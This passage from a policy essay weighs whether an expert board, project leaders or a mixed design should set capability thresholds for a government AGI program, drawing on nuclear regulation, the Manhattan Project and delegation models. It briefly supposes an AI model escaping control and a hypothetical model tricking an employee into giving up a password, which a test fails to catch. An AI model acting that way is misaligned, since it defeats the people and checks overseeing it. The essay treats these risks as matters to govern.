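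One safe flight is weak evidence of who was right, because even with a one in 50 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have come home 98% of the time. The episode shows that NASA's technical authority could record a warning but could not stop a launch the administrator wanted, much as the DNFSB cannot overrule the energy secretary. An AGI program would have less room for such a decision than Griffin did, because his crew could have retreated to the space station, and there would be no comparable fallback if a model were stolen or escaped.

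### What a president can do to a board

Moving the board outside the project's chain of command would solve NASA's problem only if the president had no other way to control the board. For 90 years, US law limited the president's power to dismiss members of some commissions. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for causes such as neglect of duty, and many other commissions had similar protection.

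The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling formally covers only the FTC, but probably ends protection against dismissal without cause at dozens of agencies that issue binding rules, judge cases or sue on the government's behalf. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld that protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AGI board would lack.

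The board's lawyers could also argue that the Court described executive power partly as carrying out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", while the board would mostly give orders to another part of the government. This argument would probably fail, because deciding whether a national security program may proceed looks at least as executive as regulating business, and the board would also bind any contractor that trained the models. If it did fail, a president who wanted to pass a threshold could dismiss the members who objected.

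A president can also leave seats empty. The DNFSB needs three members for a quorum, and DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports that a retirement in January 2025 left it with two. In *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, Shetty (2025) writes that another term ended on October 18, leaving one member. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that a recent law keeps most members from staying on after their terms expire. The Spokesman-Review quotes the GAO's warning that after a year without a quorum the board could offer "only nonbinding advice". It could no longer require the energy secretary to respond. Neglect may explain much of this, because the board has not had five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic, but a president could also leave seats empty deliberately to weaken the board.

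### Pressure on a regulator that still has its members

The NRC shows how a president can put pressure on a working regulator. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to reconsider two foundations of its radiation rules, which the order said lacked a "sound scientific basis". One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose adds cancer risk in proportion to its size. The other is the principle that plants and hospitals should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when those doses are already below the legal limit. Weeks later, Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. In February 2026, the NRC (2026) told a group of state radiation officials that its rulemaking was now subject to the presidential order on regulatory review, which also covers ordinary executive agencies.

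The commission's proposal, released in July 2026, gave the president part of what he wanted. As Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, the commission called the linear model "the most appropriate" basis for protection and kept the main dose limits, including 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year for workers. But it dropped ALARA. Below the limit, a plant could reject extra protection as too expensive, and the proposal gave $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. At that price, a shield that spares ten workers one rem each would be worth up to $52,000. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the agency also proposed higher limits on doses from radioactive material that plants release.

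The NRC may have been persuaded as well as pressured to make the change. It argued that people had come to read ALARA as "as low as possible", at high cost and with little benefit, and Zhang notes that nuclear groups had complained of this before. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) quotes the NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the commission was "just removing the ambiguity". Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* blames the order for a rushed review and says that the NRC had just confirmed the science behind ALARA.

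The Energy Department, which builds and runs its own reactors, removed similar language from its rules in 2025 without a public rulemaking. The NRC took a year longer, published its reasons and asked for comments. It kept the scientific model that the president had attacked, though it gave way on ALARA. Independence seems to have slowed and narrowed the change without preventing it. The numerical limit on workers' doses survived, but the vaguer duty to stay well below it did not. An AGI board that relied on a general duty of caution, without a numerical limit, would probably be easier to pressure.

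A regulator can also narrow its own sources of advice. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, November 2026) reported that the NRC would limit reviews by its independent committee of reactor experts to safety-significant issues, such as those raised by "truly novel" technologies. The change was partly meant to meet licensing deadlines set by the May 2025 order. The committee's chairman supported it, and concentrating scarce experts on new designs may be sensible. But the NRC now decides more often whether to ask for the committee's advice. A law for an AGI program could avoid this by listing the reviews it requires.

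### Protections that remain

After *Slaughter*, the most useful protection is a rule that an AGI project cannot pass a checkpoint without the board's vote. The weapons plants keep running when the DNFSB has no members, but under this rule an empty board would stop the AGI project, so the president would need working members to get AGI. Federal law does not normally let the president install acting members on a board that governs an independent agency, so replacements would need Senate confirmation or a recess appointment.

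The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority, and that the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. The exact wording would matter. Suppose the board has five seats, approval takes four votes, and two members oppose a training run. If the president dismisses those two, the remaining three still cannot approve it. But if the law required only four-fifths of the members present, those three could approve it immediately.

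A president whose party controls the Senate could still fill the board with allies over a year or two. Fixed terms no longer prevent dismissal, but staggering them would at least keep a president from replacing everyone at once by waiting for their terms to expire. The law could also let members serve until their successors take office, which would close the gap that helped empty the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

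Reporting to Congress helps if members are ready to act on what they learn. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies from within, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. A stronger rule would keep any dismissal or refusal from taking effect until the defense committees had received the board's own account. After *Slaughter*, however, the courts might strike down even a short delay to a dismissal.

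Congress could instead put the experts in the legislative branch, alongside the GAO. The president appoints the GAO's head, the comptroller general, to a 15-year term with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove them. The president's choice of nominee still matters. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Nominations* (2026) lists Eric Ueland, who ran legislative affairs in Trump's first White House, as a nominee for the job.

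More seriously, a body in the legislative branch could not hold a veto. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the comptroller general dictate spending cuts to the president, because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The body's experts could test the utility model, report that it scored 8% and advise Congress to withhold money. Congress would then have to vote, which would bring back much of the delay that an expert board was meant to avoid.

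Dissents are harder to take away. NRC commissioners publish their votes, and the agency's staff can submit a formal disagreement to a three-person panel, ideally of experts outside their own chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a similar process for AGI staff, in which a representative could speak for anyone who wished to remain anonymous. If the program were secret, the law could require every dissent to be sent to the cleared members of Congress within a few days, so that the project could not choose which warnings they saw. The project's leaders could still go ahead despite a dissent, as NASA's did in 2006, but they could not later deny having been warned.

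### Capture and the small pool of experts

Even a board free of presidential influence might come to share the project's views. Its members would rely on the project for information and might hope to work there later. Regulators often depend on the staff of the companies they regulate because they have too few experts of their own. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its work on certifying the plane to Boeing employees.

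Some remedies are well known. Congress could give the board its own budget and testing staff, and bar members from joining the project or its contractors for several years after they leave the board. The NRC rotates its resident inspectors, who work full-time at nuclear plants, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

These rules also shrink an already small pool of qualified people. Suppose that 200 people in the country can properly judge a safety case and the project hires 150 of them. If a ban on recent ties to AI companies excludes 40 of the other 50, ten remain for the board and its entire staff. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous AI behavior, and from the Pentagon's weapons testers. The board would be easier to fill if its members only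 needed to question a safety case well while a larger staff checked the details. People also disagree about whether anyone outside the project can know enough to do even that.

The choice of experts would also affect how strict the board is. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew more of them saw more danger. She wants members who understand such risks, so her board would probably be more cautious than a random group of AI researchers. Her supporters can argue that studying the problem makes people worry more, while critics can argue that worried people are more likely to study it. The survey doesn't show which is right. For the DNFSB, the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. A similar list for AI could at least prevent the project or its critics from making the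 first selection.

The board would have a reason to be too cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster it had allowed but might never learn of the benefits it had delayed. The NRC described this kind of drift toward caution when it complained that "reasonably achievable" had turned into "possible". If China were close to building AGI with weaker safeguards, a needless six-month halt could be dangerous, yet Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board leave such strategic questions to others as far as it can. Under her proposal, officials who thought the board had judged safety correctly but given too little weight to the race with China could not overrule it. They would have to persuade its members, replace them or ask Congress to change the law.

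## The case for leaving thresholds to project leadership

Supporters of leadership control object to an expert board mainly because no official could overrule it to keep ahead of China. They would let the project's director set and change the thresholds and grant waivers. The director would answer only to more senior officials and ultimately to the president.

### What leaders know and how fast they can act

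The project's leaders see test results first. Suppose the model in the utility example breaks into the replica network in 8 of 100 attempts. The director can ask the testers directly how it got in, and learn that six of the eight successes used a password someone had left in the test files by mistake. A board would need a briefing to find that out, and Congress might need a hearing.

Leaders can also act within hours, which is useful when waiting is dangerous. If foreign hackers were inside several power companies' networks, and the model at 8% were the best tool for finding the vulnerabilities they used, a director could waive the threshold that afternoon and lend the model to the defenders. Speed matters little for stopping work, since Hastings-Woodhouse's plan already lets any member of the technical staff halt a training run.

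Secrecy is another reason to keep the decision inside the project. The director and a few aides already hold clearances for both the model and the intelligence on rival states, and each additional person who must approve a decision might leak it. The thresholds may be sensitive too. If China knew that the program stopped at 5% on a certain test, it could infer from news of a pause roughly what the model could do. The government could also clear the members of a board, though people disagree about how much outsiders could learn even then.

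Leaders can also weigh technical risk against a rival's progress, which a board confined to safety could not. Suppose they think that continuing now carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that three months of security work would halve it. During those months, a rival with weaker safeguards might reach AGI first, which they think would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the rival has a 2% chance of getting there in that time, the total risk of waiting is

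0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 0.7%,

so waiting is safer. If the rival's chance is 10%, waiting raises the total to about 1.45%, and the project should continue. The answer changes at about 5%, so it depends on an intelligence estimate that few people outside the government's leadership would see.

Supporters also argue that leadership control is more democratic than control by a board, because voters can remove a president but not an appointed expert. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", and the *Fact Sheet* (2026) on it describes a chain that runs "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter".

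The memorandum could apply to a government AGI program, since it lets national security agencies develop their own AI when commercial products do not suit them. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and has defense and intelligence officials write standard testing methods for the president's advisers to review. It sets no capability thresholds, so the same officials would presumably choose them.

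However, elections are a weak check on a secret program. Voters cannot punish a president for raising a threshold they have never heard of, and a president in a second term cannot run again. Many Americans also dislike giving one person this kind of power. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites polling in which most respondents were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. She thinks the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is useful mainly as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person.

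### Tests that are hard to write in advance

A threshold written by people outside the project can stop harmless work and miss a dangerous model. Suppose a statute stops any model that scores above 5% on a test of breaking into a replica network. One model might pass 5% only because it had memorized a published solution to a similar exercise. Another might score 1% because, instead of attacking the network's software, it would trick an employee into giving it a password, which the test does not allow. The testers might notice both problems within a day, but the statute would still stop the first model and let the second through.

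Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, offers some evidence for leaving thresholds to project leadership. In version 3.4, in force since July 8, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. In October 2024, it had stopped relying on tests chosen beforehand because they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Its most accurate tests changed so often that having the company's board approve them in advance was impractical. Anthropic also relaxed a rule requiring comprehensive testing every three months, because staff were spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones.

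The company now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, much like the safety case described earlier. Its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development may continue. Supporters of leadership control want a similar arrangement for a government program.

In the same document, however, Anthropic writes that the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and "which such arguments are adequate". It favors national regulation as one way to do this. An outside board could also revise tests and evaluate arguments, so Anthropic's experience is better evidence for flexible tests than for letting leaders judge themselves. A company also has its own reasons to prefer flexible rules, and critics cite cases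 where developers loosened thresholds as their models approached them.

### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case in which a project's leaders may have set their own limit on a catastrophic risk. In 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was working on bomb theory in Berkeley with a small group of physicists. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reactions might spread through the whole atmosphere.

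Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, recalled working through the problem and finding such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He said that Teller soon agreed, and that Oppenheimer did too when he returned from seeing Compton.

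The story of a numerical limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth had been above about three in one million, and that it was slightly lower.

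About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. If Buck's account is right, Compton was willing to accept that risk on behalf of people who did not know the project existed.

There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. Buck was reporting a conversation about events 17 years earlier. Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, gives no such number and describes a stricter condition, which was that the physicists had to conclude firmly that a bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

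The fullest surviving calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared how fast nitrogen reactions would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the heating was faster. Where they were unsure of the physics, they assumed the worst, including that nitrogen nuclei would react far more readily than was likely.

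Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin was smallest, at a factor of about 1.6, when the air was hotter than 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required completely fissioning more than 1,000 metric tons of material, while the first atomic bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram. The three physicists still called for more work, because their argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

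Inside Science dates the report to 1946, a year after the first atomic test. According to Bethe, earlier work had already settled whether the atmosphere would catch fire, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it before the test.

The decision to continue stayed with the project. Teller raised the danger, Oppenheimer reported it, Compton allowed the work to go on, and the project's own physicists checked the answer. Robert Serber, who was in the Berkeley group, recalled that the worry got into a document sent to Washington, where officials kept asking about it. But no known record shows that President Roosevelt, Congress or an outside panel decided how much risk was acceptable.

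The Manhattan Project provides an important argument for leadership control. No legislature could have set a threshold in 1942 for the risk of a bomb igniting the nitrogen in the atmosphere, because almost nobody outside the project knew enough to think of it. The project's scientists noticed the risk three years before the first test, took it seriously and correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, without revealing the bomb to Germany.

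But Compton, who reportedly set the limit, may never have checked it. Bethe said that Compton saw neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones, and that the fear still haunted Compton after the war. The physicists who did check were building the bomb themselves. They could rely on well-understood physics, and no bomb they could build would come close to the dangerous temperature. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a new AI model will behave, so the leaders of an AGI program would find it much harder to show that they had stayed within their limit.

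Weapons scientists also made serious mistakes on less extreme questions. In 1954, they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because a form of lithium they had expected to contribute little reacted strongly. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The Manhattan Project's leaders also misjudged their rival. They feared Germany would build a bomb first, but according to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up by 1942. American investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, yet the project did not slow down. It had begun as a race with Germany and continued as a way to end the war with Japan. In the earlier arithmetic, AGI program leaders who put the rival's chance at 10% when it was 2% would continue when waiting was safer.

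### What Washington prefers now

The Trump administration favors safety arrangements that the executive branch runs and companies join voluntarily. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates the closest US example of a capability threshold under executive control. It orders officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

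Crossing this threshold does not stop any work. A developer may choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the executive order set 90 days. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory license for new models.

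WSGR Data Advisor expects the NSA's decisions to work as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking. That would let officials update the threshold quickly, but outsiders may not know whether they have loosened it. The administration finalized its framework for testing companies' models in August and had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose signers range from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, accepts that some details may need to stay secret but argues that Congress still needs full access to the framework to write good laws.

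PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department that tests AI, are reporting informally to a White House office. This may help officials get results sooner, but it could also make it harder for the testers to deliver bad news about a project the president wants to finish.

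On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord calls for four kinds of safety checks at each company, including some by outsiders and by independent board members, and mentions the possibility of future laws.

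The companies have since agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

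The accord governs companies, so it would not apply to a government program, but it suggests that an AGI program started by this administration would probably leave thresholds to executive officials. However, a company that signed the accord makes its promises to someone outside the company, while in a government program the officials making and receiving such promises would all work for the president.

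### Blame for delay and blame for disaster

A director who can loosen a threshold has a conflict of interest, because the president will blame the director if the program is late. An expert board is meant to avoid this conflict. A halt causes a visible delay, while the disaster it is meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

Supporters reply that leaders would be blamed for a disaster too, and much more severely. A director who let thieves steal a dangerous model would lose their reputation and perhaps go to prison. In the worst cases, the director might die along with everyone else. Leaders who understand this have a strong reason to be careful, as Compton seems to have been.

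But the penalty for one person has a limit, however large the harm to the public. Suppose a halt would certainly miss the deadline, and a disaster would be ten times as bad for the director personally as missing it. A director who considered only these personal consequences would continue whenever the chance of disaster was below 10%. That is 1,000 times the acceptable risk of one in 10,000 in the utility example. Most directors would also care about other people, but a system that relies on this offers little protection from one who doesn't, or who is too optimistic.

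Supporters can also point out that a government project has no market rivals, unlike the companies whose thresholds provide most of the evidence. It does not need to release a product before a competitor does or persuade investors that it is ahead. Anthropic says it stopped promising to meet its full safety standards regardless of what others did because a company that paused alone might let less careful developers set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. A government that had brought all the country's leading AI work into one project could make that promise more easily.

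Yet a rival state or a deadline announced by the president can create the same pressure as a rival company. NASA had no commercial competitor when its managers kept flying shuttles that were shedding foam. The director would also help judge whether the project was far enough ahead to wait, and could easily find a reason to think China was close.

Anthropic's top executives cannot decide alone to go ahead when the decision depends heavily on the claim that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The company's board and a separate trust that helps choose the board must also approve the risk report. A government could similarly let the project's director grant waivers for technical reasons, such as a faulty test, but require approval from outside the project when the reason is a rival's progress.

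## The case for dividing the powers, with a simple model of the choice

A government could divide all five powers over a threshold. In one mixed design, Congress writes a ceiling and a procedure into law, an expert board sets the working threshold anywhere below that ceiling, and the project's leaders may only tighten the threshold or halt work.

In the utility example, Congress might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout per year and forbid any threshold above 25% on the replica network. The board then uses the risk formula to set the threshold at 5%. If the project's leaders learn that a foreign spy has been working in the data center, they can lower the threshold to 2% the same day, but they need the board's approval to raise it above 5%.

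| Power | Who holds it | In the utility example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the acceptable risk | Congress | One chance in 10,000 per year, and no threshold above 25% |
| Turning it into a testable level | The board, using the procedure in the statute | 5% |
| Judging whether a model has crossed it | The board, though leaders may also declare a crossing | After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the board cannot rule out a crossing, so work stops |
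| Changing the level | Leaders may tighten it, the board may loosen it up to the ceiling, and only Congress may raise the ceiling | Leaders go to 2%, the board to 10%, Congress to 30% |
| Granting a waiver | The board, up to the ceiling | A model at 8% may proceed for 90 days, but one at 30% may not |

The ceiling limits the damage if the board makes a mistake or a president fills it with allies. If someone persuades the board that the yearly chance of theft is 0.2% instead of 2%, the formula gives a threshold of 50%, but the board cannot set it above 25%. The ceiling is crude, so the board can set a lower threshold when the risk is high. If the true chance of theft is 20%, the threshold should be 0.5%, and the ceiling alone would be far too lax.

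The design gives up some speed. A director who wanted to lend a model at 8% to the defenders of a power grid that afternoon would have to reach the board first.

### Who supports parts of this design

Several proposals for regulating private companies include parts of this division. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum standards that every developer must meet, while "still permitting any company to adopt stricter internal thresholds". They call such a standard a floor because it sets a minimum level of safety. It works like the ceiling described here because it limits how loose a threshold may be.

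*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the Tony Blair Institute's position paper on a planned British AI law, recommends keeping most technical details, including thresholds, out of primary legislation and leaving them to "competent and sufficiently resourced authorities". It also opposes turning Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, into a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A country that took this advice might let one body run the tests and another rule on the results.

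Experts seem to favor shared control in general more than any particular version of it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts rated statements in the fall of 2024, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Leaving thresholds to AI companies alone scored -1.43, and leaving them to governments alone scored -0.42. Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. Having governments set outer bounds and companies set their own thresholds within them scored -0.03, so respondents were neutral on average.

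That last option resembles the mixed design without the expert board, which may be why it did much worse than the panels. Respondents strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). For checking whether a model has crossed a threshold, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to the companies themselves (0.79). The survey did not cover governments that build AI themselves.

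### A model of the choice

Economists have a standard model for deciding how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström introduced it in 1977, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended it in 1991. *Random Cap* (Jia 2026) lists some of its uses. For example, a legislature that cannot foresee every spending need might leave spending to officials who can see those needs, but set a deficit ceiling because they may overspend.

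Let 0 stand for the strictest threshold that anyone can reasonably defend and 1 for the loosest. In the utility example, 0 could be a success rate of 0.5%, 1/2 could be 5% and 1 could be 50%. These are the right thresholds if the yearly chance of theft is 20%, 2% and 0.2%, respectively. The right threshold, t, lies somewhere on this scale. Congress does not know where when it writes the law, and it considers every point equally likely.

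The loss from a wrong threshold is the square of its distance from t, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The project's leaders know t but prefer t + b, where b is their bias toward loose thresholds. If b is 0.2, they want a threshold about 2.5 times the right one, such as 12.5% instead of 5%. If b is 0.3, they want one about four times the right one.

If Congress fixes the threshold itself, its best choice is the midpoint, 1/2. The distance between the threshold and t is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2. The square of that distance is at most 1/4 and averages a third of that, so the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

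If the leaders choose freely, they are always wrong by b, so the loss is b². That is less than the loss under the fixed statute when b is below about 0.29.

Congress can also let the leaders choose any threshold up to a ceiling of 1 - b. When t is below 1 - 2b, the ceiling does not affect them, and they choose t + b at a loss of b². When t is higher, they choose the ceiling, which lies in the middle of the remaining range. The distance from t is then between 0 and b, for an average loss of b²/3. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

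(1 - 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² - 4b³/3.

With b = 0.2, for example, the ceiling is 0.8, or about 20% on the replica network, and the average loss is 0.029.

An expert board would be less biased than the leaders but would also know less. Suppose its bias is 0.05 and its estimates of t have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, so they are typically off by a factor of up to about two in either direction. The board's average loss is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation, or 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025.

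| Arrangement | Loss if b = 0.2 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute fixed at 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Leaders choose freely | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Leaders choose up to a ceiling of 1 - b | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Expert board chooses freely | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Board chooses up to a ceiling of 0.85, and leaders may tighten | 0.016 | 0.019 |

The mixed design, in the last row, does best because each participant corrects a different error. The ceiling of 0.85 (25% on the replica network) keeps the board from setting the threshold any higher when it badly overestimates t, and by itself cuts the board's loss from 0.025 to about 0.020. Leaders with a bias of 0.2 find the board's estimate too loose even for them about 16% of the time, and tighten it. Leaders with a bias of 0.3 do so less often, but the loss rises only slightly.

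These results depend on assumptions about the board that nobody has measured. If the board's bias stays at 0.05 but the standard deviation of its error rises above 0.16, the board alone does worse than leaders with a bias of 0.2 and a ceiling. Leaders with a ceiling also beat the original board if their bias is below about 0.18. The actual size of that bias depends partly on whether builders' thresholds rise as capabilities approach them.

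### Why use a ceiling?

Ball and Gao (2023) explain in *Benefiting from Bias* that the best ceiling equals the average right choice in the cases where the ceiling constrains the leaders. This general rule gives the ceiling of 1 - b. If b is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.8, the leaders reach it whenever t is above 0.6, and the average of t between 0.6 and 1 is 0.8. More biased leaders should get a lower ceiling. At a bias of 1/2, it falls to the midpoint and they have no useful discretion left.

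Under these assumptions, no rule that bases the outcome on what the informed side reports can do better, even if it uses lotteries. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove this in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*.

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that even the best ceiling is so restrictive that in some cases both sides would prefer to exceed it. If t is 0.95, for example, Congress and the leaders would both prefer 0.95 to 0.8. But if Congress lets the leaders exceed the ceiling whenever they report such a case, the leaders will report one too often. So even a correct mid-program request to raise the ceiling can be a bad reason to let the leaders raise it themselves.

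Congress might have better options if it knew more about t. Jia gives an example in which the right choice is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent's bias is 0.1. A rule that allows only those two values makes the agent pick the right one every time, while the best ceiling has a loss of 0.005. If the right threshold depended mainly on whether the model was stored on an isolated network, Congress could allow only one strict level and one loose level.

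Congress might also know too little to treat every value of t as equally likely. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, look for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst case. When b is at most 1/2, they find that no fixed rule, including a ceiling, can guarantee a loss below b², because leaders may always face a case in which the rule lets them act on their full bias. A better guarantee requires a lottery. The rule always allows a strict default, forbids a range just above it, and leaves to chance how much freedom leaders get beyond that range. For b = 0.2, the paper's formula shows that this lowers the guaranteed loss only from 0.040 to 0.039, which hardly seems enough to justify setting a safety limit by lottery.

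The case for a ceiling is strongest when the two sides mostly agree. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) shows that a continuous range of permitted choices is best when the two sides' preferences are aligned closely enough. In *Relational Delegation* (2007), they study a principal who deals with a series of agents and find that a ceiling of this type is best for almost any distribution of t when biases are small.

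### What the model leaves out

A threshold that is too strict delays the program, while one that is too loose may lead to an irreversible disaster. The model gives the two errors equal weight. If errors on the loose side get nine times as much weight, the best fixed statute falls from 1/2 to 1/4 (from 5% to about 1.6% on the replica network), with an average loss of about 0.19. Leaders with a bias of 0.2 who choose freely now have a loss of 0.36, much worse than the statute, which they beat when the errors had equal weight. A ceiling still helps, but the best one falls from 0.8 to 0.4 (about 3%), and the leaders' loss of 0.17 is only slightly lower than the statute's. A board could reduce the loss to about 0.06 if it deliberately aimed low enough to allow for its own errors. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to set stricter limits and give leaders less freedom.

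The leaders' bias may also grow as a model nears the threshold. Suppose they have no bias in nine decisions out of ten, because no model is close, and a bias of 0.6 in the tenth. Their average bias is only 0.06, but their average loss is 0.036, about what a constant bias of 0.19 would produce. Their record in the nine easy decisions would be little help in predicting the tenth. This is a reason to let leaders help choose a threshold early but not to let them loosen it later.

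Congress does not know b either. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average loss when leaders choose freely is 0.05, up from 0.04 with a known bias of 0.2, and the best ceiling drops from 0.80 to about 0.78. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, finds that a single ceiling for everyone is best if the principal dislikes large errors enough. Otherwise, offering the agent a choice of rules can help by revealing how biased the agent is. Tanner and colleagues find that when Congress knows only the largest possible bias, the rule designed for that bias still gives the best guarantee. Both the arithmetic and this last result support a cautious estimate of b.

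The model's most serious omission may be the leaders' control over much of the evidence. In the model, the board's error is independent of the leaders', but a board that learns about the program from them may inherit their bias. If the board's bias rises from 0.05 to 0.15, its loss rises from 0.025 to 0.045, which is worse than leaving the choice to leaders with a bias of 0.2 under a ceiling.

A board with no evidence of its own could do even worse. Goltsman and colleagues study a decision-maker who relies entirely on reports from the better-informed side and cannot commit in advance to how it will use them. The informed side has a reason to exaggerate and the decision-maker has a reason to discount the reports, so only rough information gets through. Even with the best neutral go-between, the average loss is at least b(1 - b)/3 when b is no more than 1/2. For a bias of 0.2, this minimum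 is 0.053, so the government would do better to let the leaders choose freely, at a loss of 0.040. For a bias of 0.3, it is 0.070, which is better than free choice but worse than a ceiling. A board therefore needs its own testers and direct access to the model. If it can't have them, the government should rely more on a statutory ceiling, which works without the leaders' cooperation.

The model also assumes that the leaders know t exactly, which no one developing a new kind of AI could. If their estimates have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, their loss when they choose freely rises by 0.01. This weakens the case for leadership control. On the other hand, the model assumes that they learn t without effort. Ball and Gao point out that someone who has to work to learn the facts has little to gain from doing so if they have little control over the decision. If only the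 board can loosen a threshold, the leaders may stop studying whether it is right. The law could counter this by requiring the project to produce its own risk estimate before every board decision.

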